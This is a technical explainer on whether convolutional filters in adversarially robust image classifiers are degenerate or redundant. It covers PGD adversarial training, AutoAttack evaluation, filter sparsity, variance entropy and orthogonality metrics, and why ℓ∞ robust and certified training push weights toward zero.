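# Degenerate and redundant convolutional filters in adversarially robust image classifiers

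## Convolutional filters, adversarial attacks and robust training

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "truck" or "frog". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which can do well on ordinary photographs but fail on the same photographs after changes too small for a person to notice. Deliberately searching for such changes is called an adversarial attack. A robust model is trained to resist these attacks, while a standard model is trained only on unaltered images. Convolutional networks, a common type for image work, slide small grids of weights called filters across an image, and the two kinds of training produce different filters. Researchers disagree on whether the filters of robust models are degenerate, meaning near zero, near-copies of one another, or no different from random numbers.

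### How a convolutional layer works

A greyscale image is one grid of numbers, called a channel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A filter is a k×k grid of weights, most commonly 3×3, that links one input channel of a layer to one output channel. The layer places the filter over a patch of the input channel, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and records the sum of the products. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats.

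Here is a layer with two input channels and one output channel, with 2×2 filters to keep the arithmetic short:

```
Channel A     Filter A      Result A
0  0  1       -1  1         0  2
0  0  1       -1  1         0  2
0  0  1

Channel B     Filter B      Result B
1  1  1       0.5  0        0.5  0.5
1  1  1       0    0        0.5  0.5
1  1  1
```

Filter A gives a high number where dark pixels on the left meet bright pixels on the right, so it detects a vertical edge. Filter B passes on half the brightness of one pixel. The layer adds the two results position by position, which gives 0.5 and 2.5 in each row. Filters A and B form a filter bank, which is the set of all filters that together produce one output channel. A layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 128 filter banks of 64 filters each, or 8,192 filters.

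The layer then usually adds a bias, which is one learned constant per output channel, and a ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero. With a bias of −1, the rows become −0.5 and 1.5, and the ReLU changes them to 0 and 1.5. Before the ReLU, many networks also apply batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each output channel to a learned mean and spread. Because of this rescaling, a filter bank with small weights can still produce large activations.

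The final grid, with 0 and 1.5 in each row, is a feature map, which contains the activations that one filter bank produces for one image. The next layer takes the feature maps as its input channels. Feature maps change with every image, while filters stay fixed once training ends. Researchers can therefore look for redundancy in either the weights or the activations, and the results may differ.

### Adversarial perturbations and their budgets

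Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that the network misclassifies after classifying the original correctly. The altered image must still be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and must lie within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation budget.

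The meaning of ε depends on how one measures distance. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no pixel value may change by more than ε, but all of them may change at once. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32×32 pixels in three channels, or 3,072 values. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is eight of the 256 brightness levels. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which allows an attacker to shift every value by about two levels or a single value by half its full range.

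For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, mention the criticism that the established budgets are too large and allow perturbations that a detector can easily spot.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

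$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of perturbations δ within the budget. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

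Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Adversarial training approximates it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which under an ℓ∞ budget runs as follows:

1. Start from the image plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
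4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where Π is the projection. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses a step of 2/255 with the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so four steps in one direction carry a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of length ε.

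During training, the attack runs again on every batch of images against the network's current weights, and the network then learns from the altered images with their original labels. This takes a lot of computation because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, estimate that it takes around nine times the arithmetic of ordinary training.

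The loss has many local maxima within the budget, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This is good evidence for using PGD in training, but there could still be rare perturbations with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

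Certified training closes that gap by minimizing an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere within the budget. PGD finds one bad perturbation, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound. A simple way to compute an upper bound is to track intervals. In the example above, if every input value can move by at most ε, the layer's sum can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights in the filter bank, which is 4.5ε. At ε = 8/255 that is about 0.14, so the activation of 1.5 must stay between 1.36 and 1.64. The method passes such intervals from layer to layer until it reaches the loss. The intervals tend to get looser along the way because the calculation allows every activation to take its worst value at once, even where no single perturbation could cause that.

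Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed. But on MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, the most robust network they tested had been trained to be provably robust. Its accuracy under attack lies between 93.32%, the proven lower bound, and 93.96%, the accuracy that remained after their strongest attacks.

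### How to measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Most networks have no proven lower bound on their accuracy against all attacks within that budget, and a network that withstands one attack on an image may still fail under another. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on that accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

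Reported robust accuracy can be far too high. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the image and uses the network's output scores instead of gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under the first version of PGD and 0.00% under the second.

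A common cause of such failures is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradient gives no useful direction for finding them. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this. The network's decisions stay the same, but the probability of the chosen class goes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model, where dividing the scores by a constant made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) offers the rule of thumb that if a model is truly robust, switching to a stronger attack should not cause a large drop in accuracy.

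AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that mask their gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes such models. When combined into randomized ensembles, they score close to the record under AutoAttack but have almost no accuracy against attacks designed for them. Mistaking a masked network for a robust one would distort any comparison between the filters of robust and standard models.

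RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known. It does not accept randomized models. The table gives leading results under ℓ∞ budgets, along with two convolutional networks for ImageNet from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). The figures for the ImageNet leader come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with standard ones.

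| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench, April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28%; 73.10% under an adapted attack | RobustBench, April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-82-12 with noise and smoothing | 90.12% | 74.32%; 73.00% under the version for randomized defences | Stalder and colleagues, June 2026 |
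| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel, July 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% (1,000 images) | Reznik and colleagues, November 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% (1,000 images) | Reznik and colleagues, November 2026 |

WideResNets are convolutional networks. The first number in their names is the depth in layers, and the second is a multiplier for the number of channels. MeanSparse is an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations. When attacks are adapted to the defence, MeanSparse and the noise-and-smoothing method both lose their lead on CIFAR-10, and the plain WideResNet-94-16 ranks first. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that network using 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Pan, Tang and colleagues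 suggest in *Rethinking RobustBench* that synthetic images resembling the test images may inflate such scores.

The leading model on ImageNet, Swin-L, is a transformer rather than a convolutional network, so the ConvNeXt-L and ResNet-101 rows are the relevant ones for convolutional filters. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher accuracy, 71.54% under AutoAttack, which is comparable with the table only if the perturbation budget was also 4/255.

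Robust models are also less accurate on clean images. Where Bunzel could match a robust model with a standard one of exactly the same architecture, the robust model's clean accuracy was on average 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet.

The claimed link between robustness and degenerate filters is disputed. In the first layer of robust networks, many filters collapse to simple thresholds on pixel values, which looks like degeneration. But when Gavrikov and Keuper compared 71 public robust models with standard models of the same architectures, they found that the filters in deeper layers were more varied and less often empty. Feature maps repeat each other more in robust networks, although more varied filters might be expected to reduce repetition.

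## What makes a filter degenerate or redundant, and how it is measured

Researchers may call a filter degenerate or redundant because of its weights, because of its activations, or because the network performs just as well without it. A filter can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

### Near-zero, repetitive and random filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected 1.46 billion 3×3 filters from 647 public networks and described three types of degeneration:

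- High sparsity: all of a filter's weights are close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the feature map.
- Low diversity: the filters in a layer have similar shapes and differ mostly in scale, so a few of them could replace the rest.
- Randomness: the weights in a filter bear no relation to their neighbours, which suggests too little training or none.

Near-zero weights can be checked in a single filter. Low diversity and randomness can only be measured across a layer, because diversity depends on how filters differ from one another, and the nine weights in a 3×3 filter are too few to tell a random pattern from a learned one.

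Gavrikov and Keuper's explanation starts from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) summarize the hypothesis roughly as the idea that in some networks a sparse subnetwork does the crucial computations because its initial weights happened to suit the task, and that a wider network is more likely to contain such a subnetwork. Gavrikov and Keuper extend this to filters, supposing that an architecture needs only so many filters to separate the classes of a dataset, and that any filters beyond that number form surplus subnetworks and degenerate. A network with far more weights than its task needs is called overparameterized.

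One study trained the same architectures with the same settings on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has as many images but 100 classes instead of ten. Many of these networks were much larger than CIFAR-10 requires. For example, a nine-layer ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, reached 94.8% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a 152-layer ResNet reached only 93.5%. Filters in the deeper layers were more often near zero and less varied, and both problems were worse on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. Some deep layers contained little more than scaled versions of the same filters.

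This is good evidence that an easy task leaves more degenerate filters, but weaker evidence for the lottery ticket explanation. That explanation concerns the weights the network relies on and does not imply that the leftover filters shrink or become copies of each other. Gavrikov and Keuper themselves suspect that the near-zero filters result from regularization, which penalizes large weights during training. Still, if degenerate filters are spare capacity, adversarial training should leave fewer of them in a given architecture, because it is the harder task.

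### Filter sparsity, variance entropy and orthogonality

Filter sparsity is the share of filters in a layer whose weights are all near zero. In their comparison of robust and standard models, Gavrikov and Keuper set the cutoff at one hundredth of the layer's largest weight:

$$S = \frac{\left|\{F \in W : \max|F| \le \max|W|/100\}\right|}{c_{\text{in}}\, c_{\text{out}}}$$

Here W is the set of all weights in the layer, F is one filter, and the denominator is the number of input channels times the number of output channels. If the largest weight is 0.5, a filter is sparse when all its weights are at most 0.005 in absolute value. The average sparsity in the CNN Filter DB collection is 0.12, but few layers are close to it. More than half of the layers have a sparsity below 0.01, and about a tenth are above 0.5.

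Variance entropy measures how evenly the filter shapes in a layer spread over the possible patterns. For 3×3 filters the calculation goes like this:

1. Write each filter as a row of nine numbers and stack the rows of all n filters into a table.
2. Subtract the mean of each column, so that only the differences between filters remain.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition. This finds nine perpendicular directions, the principal components, and a singular value σ for each that reflects how much the filters vary along it. Each component is itself a 3×3 pattern, and every filter is the mean filter plus a weighted sum of the nine patterns.
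4. Square the singular values and divide each square by their total. This gives the share a of the variance that belongs to each component.
5. Compute the entropy of the nine shares.

$$a_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i \log_{10} a_i$$

H ranges from 0, when one component holds all the variance, to log₁₀ 9 (about 0.954), when all nine hold equal shares.

Gavrikov and Keuper pooled the filters of all their standard models and found that the first component held 67% of the variance. If the other eight components shared the rest equally, each would hold 4.125%. The large component would then contribute −0.67 × log₁₀ 0.67 = 0.117 to the entropy H, and the eight small ones together would contribute −0.33 × log₁₀ 0.04125 = 0.457, so H would be about 0.57. An equal split of the remainder gives the highest possible entropy, so this is the upper limit for the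 pool. Single layers can score higher or lower than the pool of many networks.

In the same comparison they remove sparse filters before computing H, so that a layer with many near-zero filters does not automatically get a low diversity score as well. (The formula in that paper lacks the minus sign, which must be a slip, since the text calls the entropy non-negative.)

There is no natural cutoff for low diversity. The average over all layers in CNN Filter DB is 0.69, and it falls from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, so a value that is normal near the end of a network would be low near the start. For randomness, Gavrikov and Keuper do have a threshold. They drew n filters from a normal distribution, computed H, repeated this 1,000 times for each of 21 values of n between two and about two million, and fitted a curve to the lowest results:

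$$T_H(n) = \frac{1.26}{1 + e^{-0.89(\log_2 n - 2.30)}} - 0.31$$

A layer is random by this criterion if H is above T_H. The threshold depends on n because a small sample of random filters looks uneven by chance. It is 0.89 for a first layer with three input and 16 output channels (48 filters), and 0.95 for the layer of 8,192 filters in the previous section.

Orthogonality compares whole filter banks instead of single filters, which keeps the computation affordable:

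$$O = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{W}\hat{W}^{T} - I \rVert_1}{c_{\text{out}}\,(c_{\text{out}}-1)}$$

Each row of Ŵ is one filter bank, flattened and rescaled to length 1. The product ŴŴᵀ contains the cosine of the angle between every pair of banks, and subtracting the identity matrix I removes each bank's cosine with itself. The norm adds up the absolute values of the remaining cosines, so O is 1 minus the average absolute cosine. With three banks, two parallel and the third perpendicular to both, two of the six remaining cosines are 1 and the others are 0, so O = 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67.

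### Redundant feature maps

Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, define redundancy by activations. For one image, they take the feature maps at the end of a block of layers and keep those with at least one activation above a small cutoff. They compute the cosine similarity between every pair and cluster together the maps whose similarity is above 0.95. A feature map is redundant if it shares its cluster with another. The number of clusters is the effective number of active channels for that image, so 64 active maps in 40 clusters count as 40 channels. They also report the average similarity over all pairs, because the 0.95 threshold misses pairs that are slightly less similar, such as those at 0.9.

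Cosine similarity does not subtract the mean, so maps with a strong uniform background can look redundant even when their patterns are different. For example, two maps with activations (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a similarity above 0.99, although one is high exactly where the other is low.

Gavrikov and Keuper describe orthogonality as directly coupled with the diversity of feature maps, but orthogonal filters can produce very similar maps. Take a row of pixels with brightness 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, with zeros on either side, and slide two filters of two weights along it:

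```
Filter (1, 0)  ->  0 1 2 3 3 2 1
Filter (0, 1)  ->  1 2 3 3 2 1 0
```

The filters are orthogonal, since 1×0 + 0×1 = 0. But each one only copies the input, and the copies are one pixel apart, so the cosine similarity of the two maps is 25/28, or 0.89. Belmekki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Map Similarity Reduction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule for an input X, filters K₁ and K₂ and feature maps F₁ and F₂ before the ReLU:

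$$\langle F_1, F_2\rangle = \lVert X\rVert^2 \langle K_1, K_2\rangle + \sum_{n \ne 0} (X \star X)[n]\,(K_1 \star K_2)[n]$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries, and ⋆ denotes the same sum after shifting one of the two by n pixels. When the filters are orthogonal, the first term is zero, but the second can still be large because neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be alike. In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 25.

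Making filters more orthogonal usually makes their feature maps less similar, but does not guarantee it. In simulations with random inputs, Belmekki and colleagues pushed pairs of three-weight filters towards orthogonality. The similarity of the maps fell in 92% of runs with one optimizer and 68% with another. In the remaining runs it rose, on average more than a hundredfold. They conclude that filter orthogonality and feature map orthogonality are unrelated, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

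*Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that ordinary orthogonality between filter banks is necessary but not sufficient for a convolutional layer to be orthogonal as an operation. Each bank must also be orthogonal to shifted copies of itself and of the other banks.

Two filter banks can also score as redundant when their feature maps are not. Banks with exactly opposite weights, such as detectors for dark-to-bright and bright-to-dark edges, have a cosine of −1, so their orthogonality score is as low as that of two identical banks. But after a ReLU with no bias, one feature map is zero wherever the other is positive.

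### Filters that a network can do without

A filter is functionally redundant if the network performs as well without it. Casper and colleagues measure something similar by switching off randomly chosen units, which in a convolutional layer are feature maps, and counting the test images whose predicted class stays the same. They call a unit prunable if removing it makes no significant difference, and redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in the layer.

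A unit can be redundant without being prunable, or the reverse. Suppose that two units always have the same activity u, and that the next layer multiplies them by 5 and −4 and adds the results. The sum is u, so the pair is equivalent to one unit with a weight of 1. Yet removing either unit changes the sum to −4u or 5u. Both units are therefore redundant, but neither is prunable without adjusting the remaining weight. Conversely, a unit with a unique activity is prunable if the next layer multiplies it by zero.

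Both cases seem to occur in practice. Casper and colleagues trained two sets of networks that differed only in the spread of their initial random weights. As they made the networks wider, one set mainly gained prunable units and the other mainly correlated ones.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, let the rest of the network adapt. They keep a random subset of the units just before the classifier and train a new linear classifier on it. Their score is the share of units they can discard while keeping a chosen fraction δ of the full layer's performance:

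$$DR = 1 - \frac{f_{\min}}{|g|}$$

Here |g| is the number of units in the layer, and f_min is the smallest number that reaches δ on average over random choices of units. With δ = 0.9, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet could lose 90% of these units when the new task was CIFAR-10, but only 20% when the task was to recognize 102 kinds of flowers. A unit that is useless for one task may be needed for another, so a figure for functional redundancy is hard to interpret without knowing the task.

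### Where the weight measures mislead

The table gives approximate scores, calculated from the formulas, for four artificial layers with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3×3 filters. "Random" means drawn from a normal distribution.

| Filters in the layer | Filter sparsity | Variance entropy | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine weights random | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| A single weight of +1 or −1 at a random position, zeros elsewhere | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
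| One random filter bank, repeated 128 times at different scales | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| A random weight in the centre, zeros elsewhere | 0.03 | 0 | 0.90 |

The layer of random weights has the highest entropy and almost perfect orthogonality, so Gavrikov and Keuper want entropy to be high but below the randomness threshold. A score above the threshold does not prove that a network is untrained. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Gavrikov and Keuper found in *CNN Filter DB* that in trained discriminators the nine components hold nearly equal shares of the variance, between 10% and 13% each. They suggest that by the end of successful training the discriminator can no longer distinguish real images from generated ones.

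The second layer in the table has only 18 different filters (nine positions with two signs each), but its scores match those of the random layer. Variance entropy measures how evenly the filters spread over the nine directions, and a few well-chosen shapes can cover all nine. Having few shapes may not be a defect. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) examines the hypothesis of eight "master key" filters for one type of efficient network.

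Every output channel in the third layer is a scaled copy of the same one, so the layer is about as redundant as a layer can be. Only the orthogonality score detects this redundancy. The layer's entropy is 0.92, which is high but below the randomness threshold, where Gavrikov and Keuper say it should be.

The fourth layer has an entropy of zero because all its filters have the same shape. But a filter with one non-zero weight still passes on a scaled copy of its input channel, and a bank of such filters computes a weighted sum of the channels at each pixel. The banks in this layer weight the channels differently, so they are nearly orthogonal and can produce different feature maps. In a first layer, such banks can differ much less because they mix only three colour channels. With random weights, their orthogonality would be about 0.5. Nearly all the robust models in Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison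 have many filters of roughly this type in the first layer.

Batch normalization causes a different problem, because its rescaling makes the size of a filter bank's weights arbitrary. If they all shrink by a factor of 1,000, the result is practically unchanged, and Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* that the weights could in theory become vanishingly small without any loss of performance. Penalizing large weights does not make such a network simpler. According to *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017), the penalty affects only the scale of the weights and, through it, the effective learning rate.

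The relative cutoff in the sparsity formula solves part of this problem. If every weight in the layer shrinks equally, the largest weight shrinks too and the sparsity stays the same. But batch normalization rescales each output channel separately, so a single bank could shrink by a factor of 1,000 and its feature map would look the same. All the filters in that bank would nevertheless be sparse by the formula. Scale can also move between layers. If a channel's activations become 1,000 times larger and the next layer's weights for that channel become 1,000 times smaller, the network computes the same function, but the next layer may look sparser.

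Variance entropy also depends on scale, since filters with large weights dominate the variance. Orthogonality doesn't depend on the overall size of a bank, because the formula rescales each bank to length 1, but it still changes if scale moves between layers. For these reasons, the evidence that a near-zero filter is empty is strongest when other filters in the same bank are much larger and their input channels have similar activations.

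Finally, the layer after a poor filter may make up for it. Many networks follow a 3×3 convolution with a 1×1 convolution, which outputs weighted sums of the incoming feature maps. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, show that if nothing comes between the two layers, this is the same as applying weighted sums of the filters:

$$\sum_j w_j\,(F_j * X) = \Big(\sum_j w_j F_j\Big) * X$$

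A 1×1 convolution can combine the two copying filters from the earlier example into an edge detector, since (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). With nine linearly independent filters for an input channel, it can produce any 3×3 pattern. If the filters are all scaled copies of one filter, it can only produce another scaled copy.

Random filters count as degenerate, but a network can lose little accuracy by using them. Gavrikov and Keuper kept the 3×3 filters of several networks at their random initial values and trained everything else. On CIFAR-10, networks with a 1×1 convolution after each 3×3 one lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy compared with normal training, while the others lost at least 16. On ImageNet, networks with these 1×1 convolutions lost 3 to 8 points, and ResNet-18, which lacks them, lost 35.

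To study the effect in isolation, they built networks with nothing between the two convolutions and measured the variance entropy of the combined filters. Most public networks have batch normalization and a ReLU between the convolutions, so no single combined filter exists. Only the entropy of the original filters can then be measured, and it can understate the variety of patterns that the network detects. Comparing robust and standard models of the same architecture reduces this problem, since both have the same 1×1 layers, but one model may still make more use of them than the other.

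## Why robust training could push filter weights to zero

Robust training could produce degenerate filters because it penalizes large weights. The argument has four steps:

1. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can lower a weighted sum of pixels by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The sum of the absolute weights is their ℓ1 norm.
2. Robust training keeps the loss low under the worst perturbation, so it penalizes the ℓ1 norm.
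3. An ℓ1 penalty makes some weights exactly zero instead of only making all of them smaller.
4. Convolutional layers compute weighted sums, so the same should happen to the filters of a deep network.

Steps 1 to 3 hold for linear models, with some qualifications. Step 4 is much less certain.

### The penalty under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets

Suppose a linear unit computes w·x + b from pixels x, weights w and a bias b. A perturbation δ changes the output by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε. To lower the output as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative one:

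$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta) + b \;=\; w\cdot x + b - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

An edge filter with weights (1, −1) outputs 0.1 on two neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.6 and 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, can lower this output by 2ε, or 0.063, which removes 63% of it. A filter with a single weight of 1 on the brighter pixel outputs 0.6 and loses at most 0.031, or 5%.

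Edge filters are still useful for detecting strong contrasts. An edge between pixels of 0.9 and 0.1 gives an output of 0.8, and the same attack removes only 8% of it. The attack mainly harms the detection of faint contrasts, where several large weights nearly cancel and leave a small signal.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker has a limited total length to spend. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is lowest when δ points in exactly the opposite direction to w, so that δ = −εw/‖w‖₂. This gives

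$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta) + b \;=\; w\cdot x + b - \epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Under an ℓ2 attack, the penalty is the Euclidean norm of the filter's weights. For the same ε, the edge filter's output can shift 1.41 times as far as the single-weight filter's, compared with twice as far under ℓ∞. The usual ε is much larger under ℓ2, but the attacker has to spread it across the whole image.

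The ℓ1 norm favours weights of exactly zero, unlike the Euclidean norm. Shrinking a weight by a small amount lowers the ℓ1 penalty by ε times that amount, however small the weight already is, so a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the rest of the loss enough to offset the penalty. Under the Euclidean norm, the pull on a weight wᵢ is ε·wᵢ/‖w‖₂, which fades as the weight approaches zero, so even a slightly useful weight can stay nonzero.

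For example, suppose that pixel A is on average 0.3 brighter in one class than in another, and pixel B is 0.2 brighter. We want the weights that separate the class averages most while letting the attacker shift the output by at most ε. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best weights are (1, 0), which give pixel B no weight and achieve a separation of 0.3, while equal weights of 0.5 achieve only 0.25. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best weights are about (0.83, 0.55), which give pixel B two thirds as much weight as pixel A and achieve a separation of 0.36.

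*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) also trains networks against ℓ1 perturbations, which limit the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. The attacker then does best to change only the pixel whose weight is largest in absolute value, so the penalty is ε times that value. This penalty favours many weights of equal size.

### What happens in linear models

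For a linear classifier with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the worst-case loss under an ℓ∞ budget is

$$L\big(y(w\cdot x + b) - \epsilon\|w\|_1\big)$$

where L falls as the number in brackets rises. Ordinary ℓ1 regularization adds the penalty to the loss, but here it is inside the loss. If the classifier is already right about an image by a wide margin, the loss is almost flat and the penalty hardly matters. Most of the pressure towards zero therefore comes from images that the classifier gets wrong or only just gets right.

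Linear regression allows a direct comparison with standard penalties. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, rewrite the adversarial training loss without any attacker:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(|y_i - x_i^{T}\beta| + \epsilon\|\beta\|_*\right)^2$$

Here β stands for the weights, and the starred norm is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and the Euclidean norm for ℓ2 attacks. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, training the model against ℓ∞ attacks gave sparse weights, almost the same as those from the Lasso, which is regression with an ℓ1 penalty. Training against ℓ2 attacks gave results close to ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights and rarely makes any of them zero.

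Under either type of budget, all of a linear model's weights become zero once ε is large enough, because the model then does best by ignoring its input. So ℓ2 training can also set weights to zero, but it does so all at once instead of zeroing only some of them.

A small ε can be enough to make the weights sparse when there are more weights than data points. In that case, many settings of the weights usually fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that ℓ∞ training finds the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, for any ε up to a certain threshold. Deep networks also tend to have more weights than training images, but the proof does not cover them.

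### Empty filters in a certified network

The clearest example of the predicted zeros comes from certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2018) trained a small MNIST network to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 output channels, followed by two fully connected layers. Its error on unperturbed images was 1.80%, compared with 1.07% for a standard model, and no attack within the perturbation limit can raise its error above 5.82%.

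Wong and Kolter plotted a random selection of filters from both convolutional layers and described them as "highly sparse", with some filters entirely zero. They attribute this to a term in their bound:

$$-\epsilon\,\|\hat{\nu}_1\|_1$$

The vector ν̂₁ has one entry per pixel. Its computation starts from the difference between two class scores and works backwards through all the layers, replacing each ReLU whose state is uncertain with a linear approximation. ν̂₁ plays the same role for the whole network as w does for a linear unit.

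The attribution is plausible, especially as the paper mentions no separate weight penalty that could have caused the zeros. But the term penalizes the combined effect of all layers, so a network can reduce it without having zeros in any particular filter. The method could produce zeros more directly in the first layer, because it also needs a range for each output there, and the width of that range depends on the ℓ1 norm of the filter bank itself.

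Training the same network with an ℓ2 budget, which the method allows, would have been a good test. The ℓ1 norm in the bound would become a Euclidean norm, so the zeros should largely disappear. Wong and Kolter ran only ℓ∞ experiments and did not report how many filters were empty. MNIST is also an unusually favourable case, since most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white and a single pixel can give a strong signal.

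Most later methods pass intervals from layer to layer, which puts the ℓ1 norm of every filter bank into the bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval propagation as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training. *Certified Training* (2022) found that the intervals grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in most linear and convolutional layers. These factors multiply across layers, so interval training should push strongly toward smaller absolute weights throughout the network. Step 4 of the argument is therefore most convincing for this kind of training.

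### Inactive ReLUs are not empty filters

Certified training can also tighten its intervals by switching activations off. If a ReLU's input stays below zero for every perturbation within the budget, its output is always zero, so its output interval has zero width. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that interval training favours inactive ReLUs for this reason. In Wong and Kolter's certified MNIST network, more than half of the ReLUs in the first layer and 90% of those in the third layer, which is fully connected, were inactive across the whole budget. But in the second layer, more ReLUs were always active than always inactive.

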